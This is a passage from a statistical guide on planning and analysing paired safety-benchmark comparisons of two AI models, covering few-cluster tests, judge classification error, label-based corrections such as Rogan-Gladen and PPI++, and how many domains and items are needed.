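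Small data sets of this kind produce many ties, and software packages may handle them differently. The formula in the guide counts only repetitions in which t is strictly larger than the observed value. With thousands of distinct values this hardly matters, but on the eight-domain data it would give a p-value of 0.09 instead of 0.19. The sign-flip test is exact only if it also counts repetitions in which t equals the observed value.

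The symmetry assumption also matters. Suppose that A is 2 points safer than B in 90% of misuse domains and 18 points less safe in the other 10%, so that the average gap is zero. A sample of eight domains has a 43% chance of including none where A is less safe. If each domain has enough prompts to measure its gap precisely, A will then look safer in all eight, and the sign-flip test will give a p-value of 0.008. The t-test would also find a difference, and no small-sample correction can make up for a type of domain that the benchmark doesn't contain.

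### What a small number of domains rules out

With K domains there are 2^K combinations of signs. Even if every domain favours the same model, two combinations are as extreme as the data (the observed one and its mirror image), so the p-value can't be lower than 2/2^K. With five domains this minimum is 0.0625, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level, however large the gap or the number of prompts.

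Durkalski's test statistic is the square of the summed domain differences divided by the sum of their squares. It can't exceed K, the number of domains, and reaches K only when the gap is identical in every domain. The second column of the following table shows the false-positive rate when an evaluator uses the ordinary clustered formula with a threshold of 1.96, assuming equal domains with normally distributed totals.

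| Domains | False-positive rate without small-sample correction | t threshold | Smallest sign-flip p-value | Largest Durkalski statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 2.78 | 0.0625 | 5 |
| 6 | 13% | 2.57 | 0.031 | 6 |
| 8 | 11% | 2.36 | 0.008 | 8 |
| 12 | 9% | 2.20 | 0.0005 | 12 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.09 | 0.000002 | 20 |

Durkalski's statistic can't exceed the number of domains, and it must be above 3.84 to be significant, so the test can't reach significance with three domains. With four it can, but only if the gaps are almost identical, and the smallest possible sign-flip p-value with four domains is 0.125. The upper limit also makes the test slightly cautious. For K domains of equal size, the statistic X² corresponds to a squared t-statistic of (K − 1)X²/(K − X²). If the domain totals are normally distributed, the real false-positive rate is a little under 4% with eight domains and about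 4.7% with 20. The test therefore produces fewer false positives than the uncorrected clustered test, although both use a large-sample threshold.

Domains with a difference of zero don't count towards either limit. The eight-domain data set has two zeros, so its smallest possible sign-flip p-value is 0.031, the same as for six domains. This can be a serious restriction when attacks rarely succeed. If the models differ in only five of a benchmark's 20 domains, the sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.05.

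The wild cluster bootstrap has the same limits when it multiplies by 1 or −1. A common alternative draws each multiplier from six values, which gives 7,776 combinations for five clusters instead of 32. MacKinnon and colleagues report that it sometimes works much better with very few clusters. With this alternative, the p-value can fall below 0.0625, but it relies on an approximation instead of the exact symmetry argument, so a result of 0.04 from five domains deserves caution.

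### Measuring the false-positive rate directly

Economists check their standard errors with placebo regressions. They add a variable made of random numbers to a real data set, test whether it has an effect, and repeat this many times. A valid test at the 5% level should find an effect about 5% of the time. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, several studies of US earnings found much higher rates when the analysis ignored clustering or clustered below the level of the state.

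An evaluator can do something similar by swapping the labels A and B in whole domains. The swapped data keep their clustering but have no systematic difference between the models. Trying all the swaps on the eight-domain data gives the following results.

| Test | Share of label swaps with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| McNemar's test on items | 28% |
| Clustered standard error, normal threshold | 9% |
| t-test on domain means | 6% |
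| Durkalski's test | 6% |

Most of the improvement comes from accounting for clustering, and a smaller part comes from the correction for few domains. The rates are specific to these data and can change only in steps of about 3 percentage points, so the rates for the last two tests are about as close to 5% as they could be.

### Corrections in published studies

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* shows how fragile a result can be with 20 clusters, each a single test item. The researchers told a model that a request was part of a safety evaluation, that it came from a live user, or neither. To test whether instruction tuning had changed the effect of the evaluation framing on harmful responses, they compared the base version of OLMo-3 with the instruction-tuned version. A logistic regression with standard errors clustered by item gave a p-value of 0.025, but resampling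 whole items gave 0.18. For the equivalent test on refusals, the p-value hardly changed, from 0.050 to 0.062.

Harmful responses were rare, and in the instruction-trained model one item produced 29 of the 48. Some resamples therefore contained almost no harmful responses, which made the standard error unstable. The researchers attribute the higher p-value to this instability, note that the effect kept its sign in 99.5% of resamples, and retain 0.025 as their main result. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make 0.025 reliable, because that value comes from a large-sample approximation applied to 20 clusters and a rare outcome. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that little is known about how such tests behave in small samples of logistic data, and that resampling whole clusters can also produce far too many or too few significant results. The evidence for an effect on harmful responses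 is best treated as suggestive.

One result in the same study has just enough non-zero differences for the sign-flip test to reach significance at the 0.05 level. In the instruction-trained model, six items had fewer harmful responses under the evaluation framing than under the live-user framing, none had more, and 14 showed no difference. The researchers report a p-value of 0.024 from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size. With six non-zero differences in the same direction, the sign-flip p-value is 0.031 whatever their sizes. If one of those six items had shown no difference, the sign-flip p-value would have been 0.0625.

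Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, tested a much larger effect. They asked eight models who usually performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then had the models write scripts and other media about someone performing them. The written media were 0.72 points more male than the direct answers on a scale from −2 (male) to 2 (female). The analysis clustered its 37,707 responses by task, so the relevant sample size was 22. The wild cluster bootstrap raised the p-value from 0.00022 to 0.0018, still far below 0.05. A t distribution with 21 degrees of freedom would have given about 0.0014, making most of the correction without a bootstrap.

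In a secondary check, Kazemi and colleagues reduced the direct answers to three categories to match the coding of the written media. The estimated shift fell to 0.54 points, and the bootstrap raised its p-value from 0.044 to 0.053. Corrections of this size can change whether a result 2.0 standard errors from zero is significant, though they rarely matter at 3.7 standard errors.

Even with more clusters, the count can be misleading. In their guide, MacKinnon and colleagues studied how the minimum wage is related to work and education among about 1.5 million American teenagers. When they tested its relationship to whether a teenager was a student, clustering by state, the p-value was 0.0045 with the t distribution and 0.024 with the wild cluster bootstrap. There were 51 clusters, but the effective number was only about 13 because the states differ so much.

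Their result for employment depended on the choice of cluster. The bootstrap p-value was 0.0145 when each state in each year was a separate cluster (765 clusters) and 0.21 when they clustered by state. An evaluator with only eight domains could get more clusters by using template families, but this helps only if templates in the same domain are independent of each other. Otherwise the test ignores the correlation between them. One cautious rule in the guide is to cluster at whichever level gives the largest standard error, though this loses some power.

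### When the normal approximation is good enough

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which makes the average of many independent results approximately normal even though each result is only a 0 or a 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this approximation for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred data points. They accept it for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but find that on small, specialised ones it usually produces error bars that are far too narrow. They recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods, which they describe as easy to implement.

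The objection is clearly right when successes are rare. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, an evaluator who runs 100 independent prompts has a 37% chance of seeing none succeed. The usual standard error is zero in that case, and the confidence interval contains only 0%. A Wilson interval avoids this and is no harder to calculate. By contrast, if the 400 prompts in the running example were independent, they would produce about 56 discordant pairs, and the normal approximation would work well for the gap between A and B.

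When prompts are clustered, the accuracy of the theorem's approximation depends on the number of independent clusters. Miller's real examples have between 250 and 1,045 clusters, which makes the normal threshold accurate enough unless a few clusters dominate. A safety benchmark with 400 prompts in 20 domains has only 20 independent units, so Bowyer and colleagues' warning applies to it more strongly than its number of prompts suggests. But replacing the normal interval with another that still treats the prompts as independent would not fix the larger error, which comes from ignoring the domains. For A and B, ignoring the domains raises the false-positive rate to about 25%, while clustering by domain and keeping the normal threshold raises it only to about 7%.

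For domains of equal size, a t-test on the domain means is a sensible default, with the sign-flip test as a check on the normality assumption. If the domains differ greatly in size, CR3 with the t distribution and the wild cluster bootstrap are better choices. When the methods disagree, as they did for the harmful responses in the framing study, MacKinnon and colleagues advise trying further methods. An evaluator who does this should report all of the p-values, because choosing the smallest would bring back the false positives the corrections were meant to remove.

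## How judge errors change power

The calculations so far treat every verdict as correct, but real judges miss some successful attacks and count some harmless responses as successes. A judge that makes these mistakes more often on one model can make two equally safe models appear to differ. Even when its error rates are the same for both models, the comparison loses power.

### Equal error rates on both models

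A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it scores as successes. Its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it scores as failures. In these terms, the expected recorded rate described earlier, for a model with a true attack success rate of θ, is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Subtracting B's recorded rate from A's gives

p(A) − p(B) = (θ(A) − θ(B)) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

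Statisticians call the last factor Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose the judge of models A and B has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so J is 0.85. On average, it records success rates of 22% for A and 16.9% for B, so the true 6-point gap shrinks to 5.1 points.

The errors also change the discordance rate. The table below groups items by their true results and shows how often the judge would record different results for A and B in each group. It assumes that the judge's errors on the two responses to an item are independent.

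| True result | Share of items | Chance that the judge records a difference | Contribution to observed discordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on both | 10% | 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 18% | 1.80 points |
| Attack succeeds on exactly one | 14% | 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% | 12.04 points |
| Attack fails on both | 76% | 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% | 7.22 points |
| All items | 100% | | 21.06 points |

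Judge errors raise the observed discordance rate from 14% to about 21%. Nine of those 21 percentage points come from items on which the models did not really differ, and four fifths of these false discordant pairs come from items that both models refused. The false pairs favour each model equally often, so they shift the split of discordant pairs between the models from 71:29 to 62:38.

With these values, McNemar's sample-size formula gives about 634 items for 80% power, compared with 303 for a perfect judge. With 400 items, power falls from 90% to about 60%, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 5.2 to about 7.5 points of true difference. The smaller gap alone would raise the requirement only to about 420 items, and the rest of the increase comes from the false discordant pairs.

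### Why specificity matters most

The next table repeats the calculation for other judges.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed gap | Observed discordance | Items for 80% power | Power with 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 points | 14.0% | 303 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 5.4 points | 14.4% | 386 | 81% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 5.7 points | 20.5% | 494 | 71% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.1 points | 21.1% | 634 | 60% |
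| 0.95 | 0.90 | 5.1 points | 26.7% | 803 | 51% |

Missing 10% of successes reduces power less than counting 5% of failures as successes, because failures are much more common. The last two judges have the same J and shrink the measured gap equally, but the comparison needs about 170 more items with the judge that has lower specificity. J alone is therefore not enough to plan a paired comparison.

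Low success rates make specificity even more important. In the earlier example, a new version lowers the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%, and every attack that works on the new version also worked on the old one. Detecting this change with 80% power would take about 1,570 items with a perfect judge, but about 9,900 with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The imperfect judge mislabels only one failed attack in a hundred, yet false positives would make up about half of the successes it records for the old version and more than two thirds for the new one.

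These figures assume that the judge's errors on the two models are independent. However, a judge that mistakes one model's refusal for compliance may make the same mistake on the other's, for instance because both refusals repeat the harmful request. Such shared errors cancel in the paired difference. If all errors were shared on items where A and B truly agree, the running example would need about 361 items instead of 634. The evaluator can avoid guessing how many errors are shared by running the judge on a pilot and using the observed discordance rate. This rate already includes the false discordant pairs, so the only other adjustment is to multiply the expected gap by J.

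Classification errors also reduce power in clinical trials that use software to extract outcomes from medical records. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, planned to use a language model to find out whether doctors had discussed the goals of care with 2,512 hospital patients. The original sample size calculation ignored classification errors. With perfect measurement, the trial could detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points between its two arms with 80% power. With the classifier's sensitivity of 82.5% and specificity of 89.2%, the detectable difference rose to 7.6 points. The researchers put the error-adjusted rates into an ordinary power formula and confirmed the results with simulations. The two arms contained different patients, so their calculation, unlike one for a paired comparison, has no discordant pairs.

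### Different error rates create a false gap

Suppose instead that A and B both have a true attack success rate of 15%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 on both, but its specificity is 0.90 on A and 0.95 on B, perhaps because A tends to discuss a harmful topic at length before declining to help. Attacks fail 85% of the time on each model, and the judge misclassifies an extra 5% of A's failures as successes. A's recorded success rate is therefore 0.85 × 5, or 4.25, points higher than B's.

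Adding items only makes such a false gap more likely to be statistically significant. If the models truly differ on 14% of items, the gap would be significant about 14% of the time with 100 items, 41% with 400, and 93% with 1,600.

Differential error can also hide a real gap. If the true rates are 20% and 14%, a specificity of 0.95 on A and about 0.89 on B would make the recorded rates equal.

Differences in the judge's sensitivity bias the comparison less when success rates are low. If two models both had a true success rate of 15%, and the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 on one and 0.85 on the other with the same specificity on both, the models would appear to differ by only 0.75 percentage points.

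The evaluator can look for differential error by asking people to label some responses from each model. Detecting a difference between specificities of 0.90 and 0.95 with 80% power takes about 435 failed attacks per model, if the labelled responses are independent. That is more than either model produces in a 400-item evaluation with true attack success rates of 15%. Finding no significant difference in a few dozen responses therefore doesn't rule out an error large enough to produce the whole result.

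### How accurate are real judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence of judge error on attacks. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. They then tested four judges on 2,746 of these, chosen so that half of the responses for each combination of attack and model were harmful. The judges' average accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

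On a balanced set, J equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so a judge with 57% accuracy has a J of about 0.14, and a comparison using it would retain only about a seventh of the true gap. But the researchers asked people to label only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that make up most of an attack evaluation, which judges usually get right. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled responses as harmful, about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). The study shows that judges are poor at separating real successes from responses that merely resemble them, but its results can't be used to estimate overall sensitivity or specificity for a power calculation.

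The results suggest that judge errors differ between models. For undisguised requests, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Chance could explain part of that gap, given an average of about 137 responses per combination of attack and model, and especially since the researchers chose it as an example. Differences in how the models write could plausibly explain the rest.

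Errors also depended on the attack. The Best-of-N attack, which tries many randomly altered versions of a prompt, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. With that many attempts, even a judge that misreads one failure in a thousand is almost certain to record a false success, if its errors on separate attempts are independent. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest recorded success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of recorded successes that were real. This adjustment removes false positives but doesn't restore the successes that the judge missed, so in the running example it would turn A's recorded 22% into 18%, below the true 20%.

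Judges and human labellers may disagree partly because they define harm differently. The labellers counted a response as harmful if the model complied, even partially and even if its instructions would not work. A judge that requires usable instructions would score badly against those labels even if it applied its own definition correctly. Sensitivity and specificity must therefore be measured against labels that use the evaluation's definition of success.

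*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much a safety score depends on the choice of judge. Three judges scored four models' responses to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by MLCommons, using several wordings of the judging instructions. Differences between the judges' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated overall safety rate. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the instructions. About 94% of the responses were safe, and most of the disagreement was about the rest.

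These shares describe an average score across models, so they probably overstate the problem for a comparison of A and B. If one judge is stricter than another by the same amount on both models, the extra strictness cancels in the difference, but if it is stricter on only one model, the difference changes. Messing's analysis counts each response as a separate item, so it doesn't show how often judges are stricter on only one model. It does show that much of the uncertainty about a score remains when prompts are added. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five versions and eight repetitions, cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduced the standard error by only another 5%.

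### Panels of judges and repeated verdicts

If judges made independent errors, a majority vote would recover most of the power lost to those errors. Three judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, would have a combined sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.99. The running example would then need about 353 items instead of 634. It would still need 634 if the three judges always made the same errors.

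Measured panels are closer to the second case. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families three sets of 1,000 natural language inference items, with tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people. On the main set, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. Applying the design effect formula to judges instead of prompts gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

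The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Even unanimous verdicts on the main set were wrong about 9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which may have made shared errors more common than they would be on clear refusals. A second test, on pairs of chatbot answers, gave a similar result of 2.0 effective votes. Neither task involved attacks, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found shared errors on harmful requests. Three of its judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges had misjudged.

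Asking one judge the same question repeatedly helps even less. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight models, with ten verdicts per item under each of three prompts. The models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the correct one, which is again not a safety task. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, because most of a judge's errors came from the item and recurred each time the judge was asked.

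Estimating a judge's error rates from disagreement between its repeated verdicts, without human labels, can miss mistakes that the judge makes consistently. Zhang and Martinez tested a standard model of this kind, which assumes that repeated verdicts on an item are independent once its true label is known. The model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the correct value. Allowing for correlated verdicts improved the estimates considerably, but that version still failed for judges with a J near or below zero.

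Some panels reduce judge errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, found that combining several judge prompts raised sensitivity and lowered the false-positive rate in a test on toxic online comments. The number of judges is a poor guide to whether a panel is worthwhile, but an evaluator can check by measuring the panel's combined sensitivity and specificity against human labels.

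### Correcting the rates with human labels

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the formula for the recorded rate can be solved for the true one:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. In the running example, it turns the measured rates of 22% and 16.9% back into the true rates of 20% and 14%.

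Correcting for judge errors does not restore the lost power. When both models share the same known error rates, the correction divides both the observed gap and its standard error by 0.85, so their ratio stays the same and power with 400 items remains about 60%. The corrected gap is a better estimate of the true gap, but it has a wider confidence interval.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of a corrected rate as

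Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of judged responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. The last two terms in the square brackets don't shrink when the evaluator adds judged responses. At low success rates the specificity term is larger, so most of the labelling should go to failed attacks. For model A, the best ratio is about three labelled failures per labelled success. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each in a pilot and then calculating the ratio.

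Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels differently. People label the responses of both models on a random subset of the items. The evaluator calculates the average paired difference from the human labels, then adjusts it using the judge's verdicts:

gap = human gap on the subset + λ × (judge's gap on the other items − judge's gap on the subset)

With λ = 1 this is the original method. PPI++, a refinement, chooses λ to minimise the variance, so if the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The human and judge verdicts on the subset are both about outputs from the models being compared, so the method allows for differential error without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the original version has a smaller variance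 than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

The following table applies these formulas to the running example. People label both models' responses on 200 items, which makes 400 labels, and the judge scores either 400 more items or an unlimited number.

| Method | Power with 400 judged items | Power with unlimited judged items |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, assuming equal error rates | 60% | nearly 100% |
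| Human labels only | 62% | 62% |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates for A and B | 35% | 59% |
| PPI++ | 79% | 89% |

The high power in the first row depends on an assumption that the judge may not satisfy. The Rogan-Gladen correction with separate error rates drops that assumption, but it does worse than ignoring the judge because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's errors. PPI++ also uses the labels as direct evidence about the models, but with this judge it can never make 200 labelled items worth more than about 380 would be without the judge. Kohli cites a related proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

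Feng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a simpler question, whether one model's failure rate is below a fixed threshold. Their test requires stronger evidence to allow for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates, and they derive the condition under which it has more power than a test that uses only the human labels. Suppose an evaluator uses a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 to show that model B's failure rate is below 20%, when the true rate is 14%. By their condition, the judge adds power if its specificity is 0.95 but reduces it if its specificity is 0.90. In their experiments, the test always had less power than an ideal version with known error rates, and PPI usually did better than their test, particularly with poor judges.

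### Corrected comparisons on real models

An evaluator can save labels by measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can make comparisons badly wrong when the rates differ between models. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with known answers, so the true difference in accuracy was known. The table gives the results for one of the two judges, Mistral Large, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

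| Method | Mathematics (true gap 0.3) | Biology (true gap 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A shared correction divides the false gap by J as if the gap were real, which enlarges it. In the earlier example of two models with true rates of 15%, the shared correction would turn the false gap of 4.25 points into 5. Fiedler's judges were much weaker than the judge in that example, so the enlargement was much greater. Separate corrections removed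 the confident error but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ gave the right direction but overestimated the gap, and its interval missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, as it did in biology. The lack of a clear difference does little to show that a shared correction is valid. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a significant gap between two models of almost equal accuracy.

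J can also be the same on two models when the judge errors differ. For example, if sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.95 on one model and 0.95 and 0.90 on the other, J is 0.85 on both, but two models with true rates of 15% would appear 5 points apart. Fiedler's checklist also includes sensitivity and specificity, and the specificities are the most important to check in attack evaluations.

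The methods also differ in which labelled responses they can use. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that PPI can be biased when the labelled responses come from a different distribution than the judged ones, for instance when the labelled set has a much higher share of successful attacks. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid then, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether the attack truly succeeded. That condition is doubtful for attacks, since the errors in *A Coin Flip for Safety* varied with the model, the attack and the request. PPI++ doesn't need the condition when the labelled responses come from a random sample of the evaluation's own items, so it is probably the better default. If errors also cluster by domain, the sample should cover enough domains to reflect that.

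### Checking only the recorded successes

When attacks rarely succeed, people can often check every success that the judge records. This removes the false positives, as long as the reviewers are right. In the running example, the judge would record about 88 successes on A and 68 on B, so people would read about 156 of the 800 responses. The check raises specificity to 1, leaves sensitivity at 0.90, and increases power with 400 items from 60% to about 81%.

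The saving is larger at low success rates. In the example where the rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, reviewing the recorded successes would cut the number of items needed from about 9,900 to about 2,090. On average, people would read only about 70 responses.

Lee, Kross and colleagues chose this approach for their hospital trial, where they estimated that reading all the records would take about 3,000 hours. They set the classifier's threshold low enough to find an estimated 92.6% of the patients with a documented discussion. People then checked the passages it flagged, which were 0.8% of the 2.64 million. An evaluator of attacks can do the same by instructing the judge to flag doubtful responses. This raises sensitivity but gives reviewers more to read. The reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote a response, or their errors could differ between the models.

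Reviewing the flagged responses can't recover successes the judge missed. If the judge misses more successes on one model than on the other, the comparison remains biased, though at low success rates this bias is usually smaller than the bias from a difference in specificity. To estimate how many successes the judge misses, people also have to read a random sample of the responses it scored as failures.

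## Planning the number of clusters, items and attempts

An evaluator who plans to compare A and B has to decide how many domains to cover, how many items to write for each, and how many times to attempt each item. More of any of these reduces the standard error, but by very different amounts. The planning goes in this order:

1. Choose the smallest difference between the models that would matter.
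2. Run a pilot on whole domains to estimate the discordance rate and the correlation of the paired differences within domains.
3. Calculate how many items the comparison would need if they were independent, multiply by the design effect, and check that there are enough domains.
4. Simulate the planned evaluation, including repeated attempts and judge errors, and change the plan if the power is too low.

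### The difference and the pilot

Evaluators should choose the difference to detect based on the decision that depends on the evaluation, not on the pilot's results. A pilot with eight domains of ten items each would estimate the gap between A and B with a standard error of about 5.7 points, so a true gap of 6 points could easily be estimated as 0 or 12. An evaluator who planned for a gap of 12 would use far too few items to detect a gap of 6 reliably.

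A pilot is more useful for estimating the variance. Miller recommends sampling whole clusters for this purpose. A pilot with one item from each of 80 domains would give a reasonable estimate of the discordance rate, but it could not be used to estimate the correlation within domains because no two items would come from the same domain.

Even with whole domains, a small pilot gives only an imprecise estimate of the correlation. If eight domains of ten items gave an estimate of 0.1, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from zero to about 0.44. With 20 domains of 20 items, the interval would run from 0.04 to 0.23, and its two ends would still lead to very different plans. It is therefore worth using evidence from earlier comparisons as well.

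Kotawala provides estimates from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 academic questions in 14 subjects. For nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks, the correlation of the paired differences within subjects had a median of 0.001 and a maximum of 0.036. This correlation was higher when the two models were less similar. In the four pairs whose item scores had a correlation below 0.6, it was between 0.003 and 0.036, and in the other five it was at most 0.001. A and B, whose item scores have a correlation of 0.52, resemble the four less similar pairs.

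These values are all well below the 0.1 assumed for A and B, so 0.1 may be pessimistic. But developers train models to refuse particular categories of request, not particular academic subjects, so attack domains could plausibly differ more than subjects do. Clustering can also matter when the correlation is low if the clusters are large. Each MMLU-Pro subject has about 859 questions, so the median design effect was 1.88.

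The pilot has to use the same clusters as the final analysis. When Kotawala split each subject into two halves and treated the halves as separate clusters, one of the six comparisons that had been too small for 80% power appeared to be large enough. The split was arbitrary, so questions in different halves of a subject were presumably as alike as questions in the same half, but the calculation left out the correlation between halves.

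### From independent items to domains

With 20 items per domain and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Since 303 independent items give 80% power, the clustered test needs 303 × 2.9, or about 879 items, which means 44 domains of 20.

The existing design has an effective sample of 138, which gives it about 47% power by McNemar's formula, compared with 90% if the items were independent. Using a t distribution lowers the power to about 44% and raises the number of domains needed for 80% power from 44 to about 46.

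Because the correlation is so uncertain, the evaluator should repeat the calculation for several values. The table uses 20 items per domain, except in the last column, which gives the fewest domains that could reach 80% power even with unlimited items in each.

| Correlation of differences | Power with 20 domains | Domains of 20 for 80% power | Fewest domains that could suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
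| 0 | 90% | 16 | no minimum |
| 0.02 | 78% | 21 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 63% | 30 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 47% | 44 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 73 | 61 |

The existing benchmark is nearly large enough if the correlation is 0.02, but it would have to be more than three times as large if the correlation is 0.2.

Planning from a pilot can work well when the pilot is informative. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) tested a pilot-based method for the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and sensitivity, with 100 observations per cluster. In one setting, the method estimated that 90% power would require 98 clusters, and simulated power with that number was 90.3%. Power fell to 82.8% with about 20% fewer clusters and rose only to 92.7% with 20% more.

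### Why more items per domain are not enough

Writing more prompts for existing domains is usually easier than finding new domains. To see how far this can help, write σ² for the variance of the paired difference on one item, K for the number of domains, m for the number of items in each and ρ for the correlation. The variance of the estimated gap has two parts:

Var(gap) = (σ²/Km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = σ²ρ/K + σ²(1 − ρ)/(Km)

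The second part shrinks towards zero as m grows, but the first doesn't contain m, so writing more items doesn't reduce it. The first part comes from variation in the gap across domains, which only adding more domains can average out.

For A and B, σ²ρ is 0.01364. With 20 domains, the standard error therefore cannot fall below √(0.01364/20), or 2.6 points, nor the minimum detectable effect below about 7.3 points. Power for the 6-point gap rises from 47% with 20 items per domain to 55% with 50 and 59% with 100, but more items cannot raise it above about 62%.

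The minimum number of domains follows from the same formula. Suppose n independent items would give the chosen power, so that the variance has to be no more than σ²/n. Even with unlimited items per domain, the variance is σ²ρ/K. The design can work only if σ²ρ/K is below σ²/n, or

K > nρ

For A and B, nρ is 303 × 0.1, or 30.3, so the minimum is about 30 domains. Hemming, Girling and colleagues recommend this check in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (2011) for medical trials with a fixed number of clusters. One of their examples is a trial of support for breastfeeding mothers, with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take 385 women per arm if their outcomes were independent. With a within-team correlation of 0.005, the minimum is two teams per arm, so the trial is feasible. With a correlation of 0.07, the minimum is 27,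 so 20 teams would be too few however many women each team recruited. The smallest rise the trial could detect would then be 12 points instead of 10.

In a trial of this kind, each arm has its own clusters and ρ is the correlation of the outcomes. A paired comparison tests both models on the same domains, so n is the paired sample size and ρ is the correlation of the differences between the two models' outcomes.

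A design just above the floor needs a great many items. These combinations all give about 80% power for A and B at a correlation of 0.1:

| Domains | Items per domain | Total items |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | no number is enough | |
| 32 | 160 | 5,120 |
| 35 | 58 | 2,030 |
| 44 | 20 | 880 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 |

The last row has 400 items, as many as the original benchmark, but spreading them over 100 domains instead of 20 raises power from 47% to 80%, provided that the new domains are really distinct and vary as much as the old ones.

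*A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units*, the protocol of a hospital trial, reports a calculated minimum of five clusters per arm. The researchers increased this to eight, which reduced the required number of participants per cluster to about 47. They then calculated power for a range of cluster numbers, cluster sizes and correlations.

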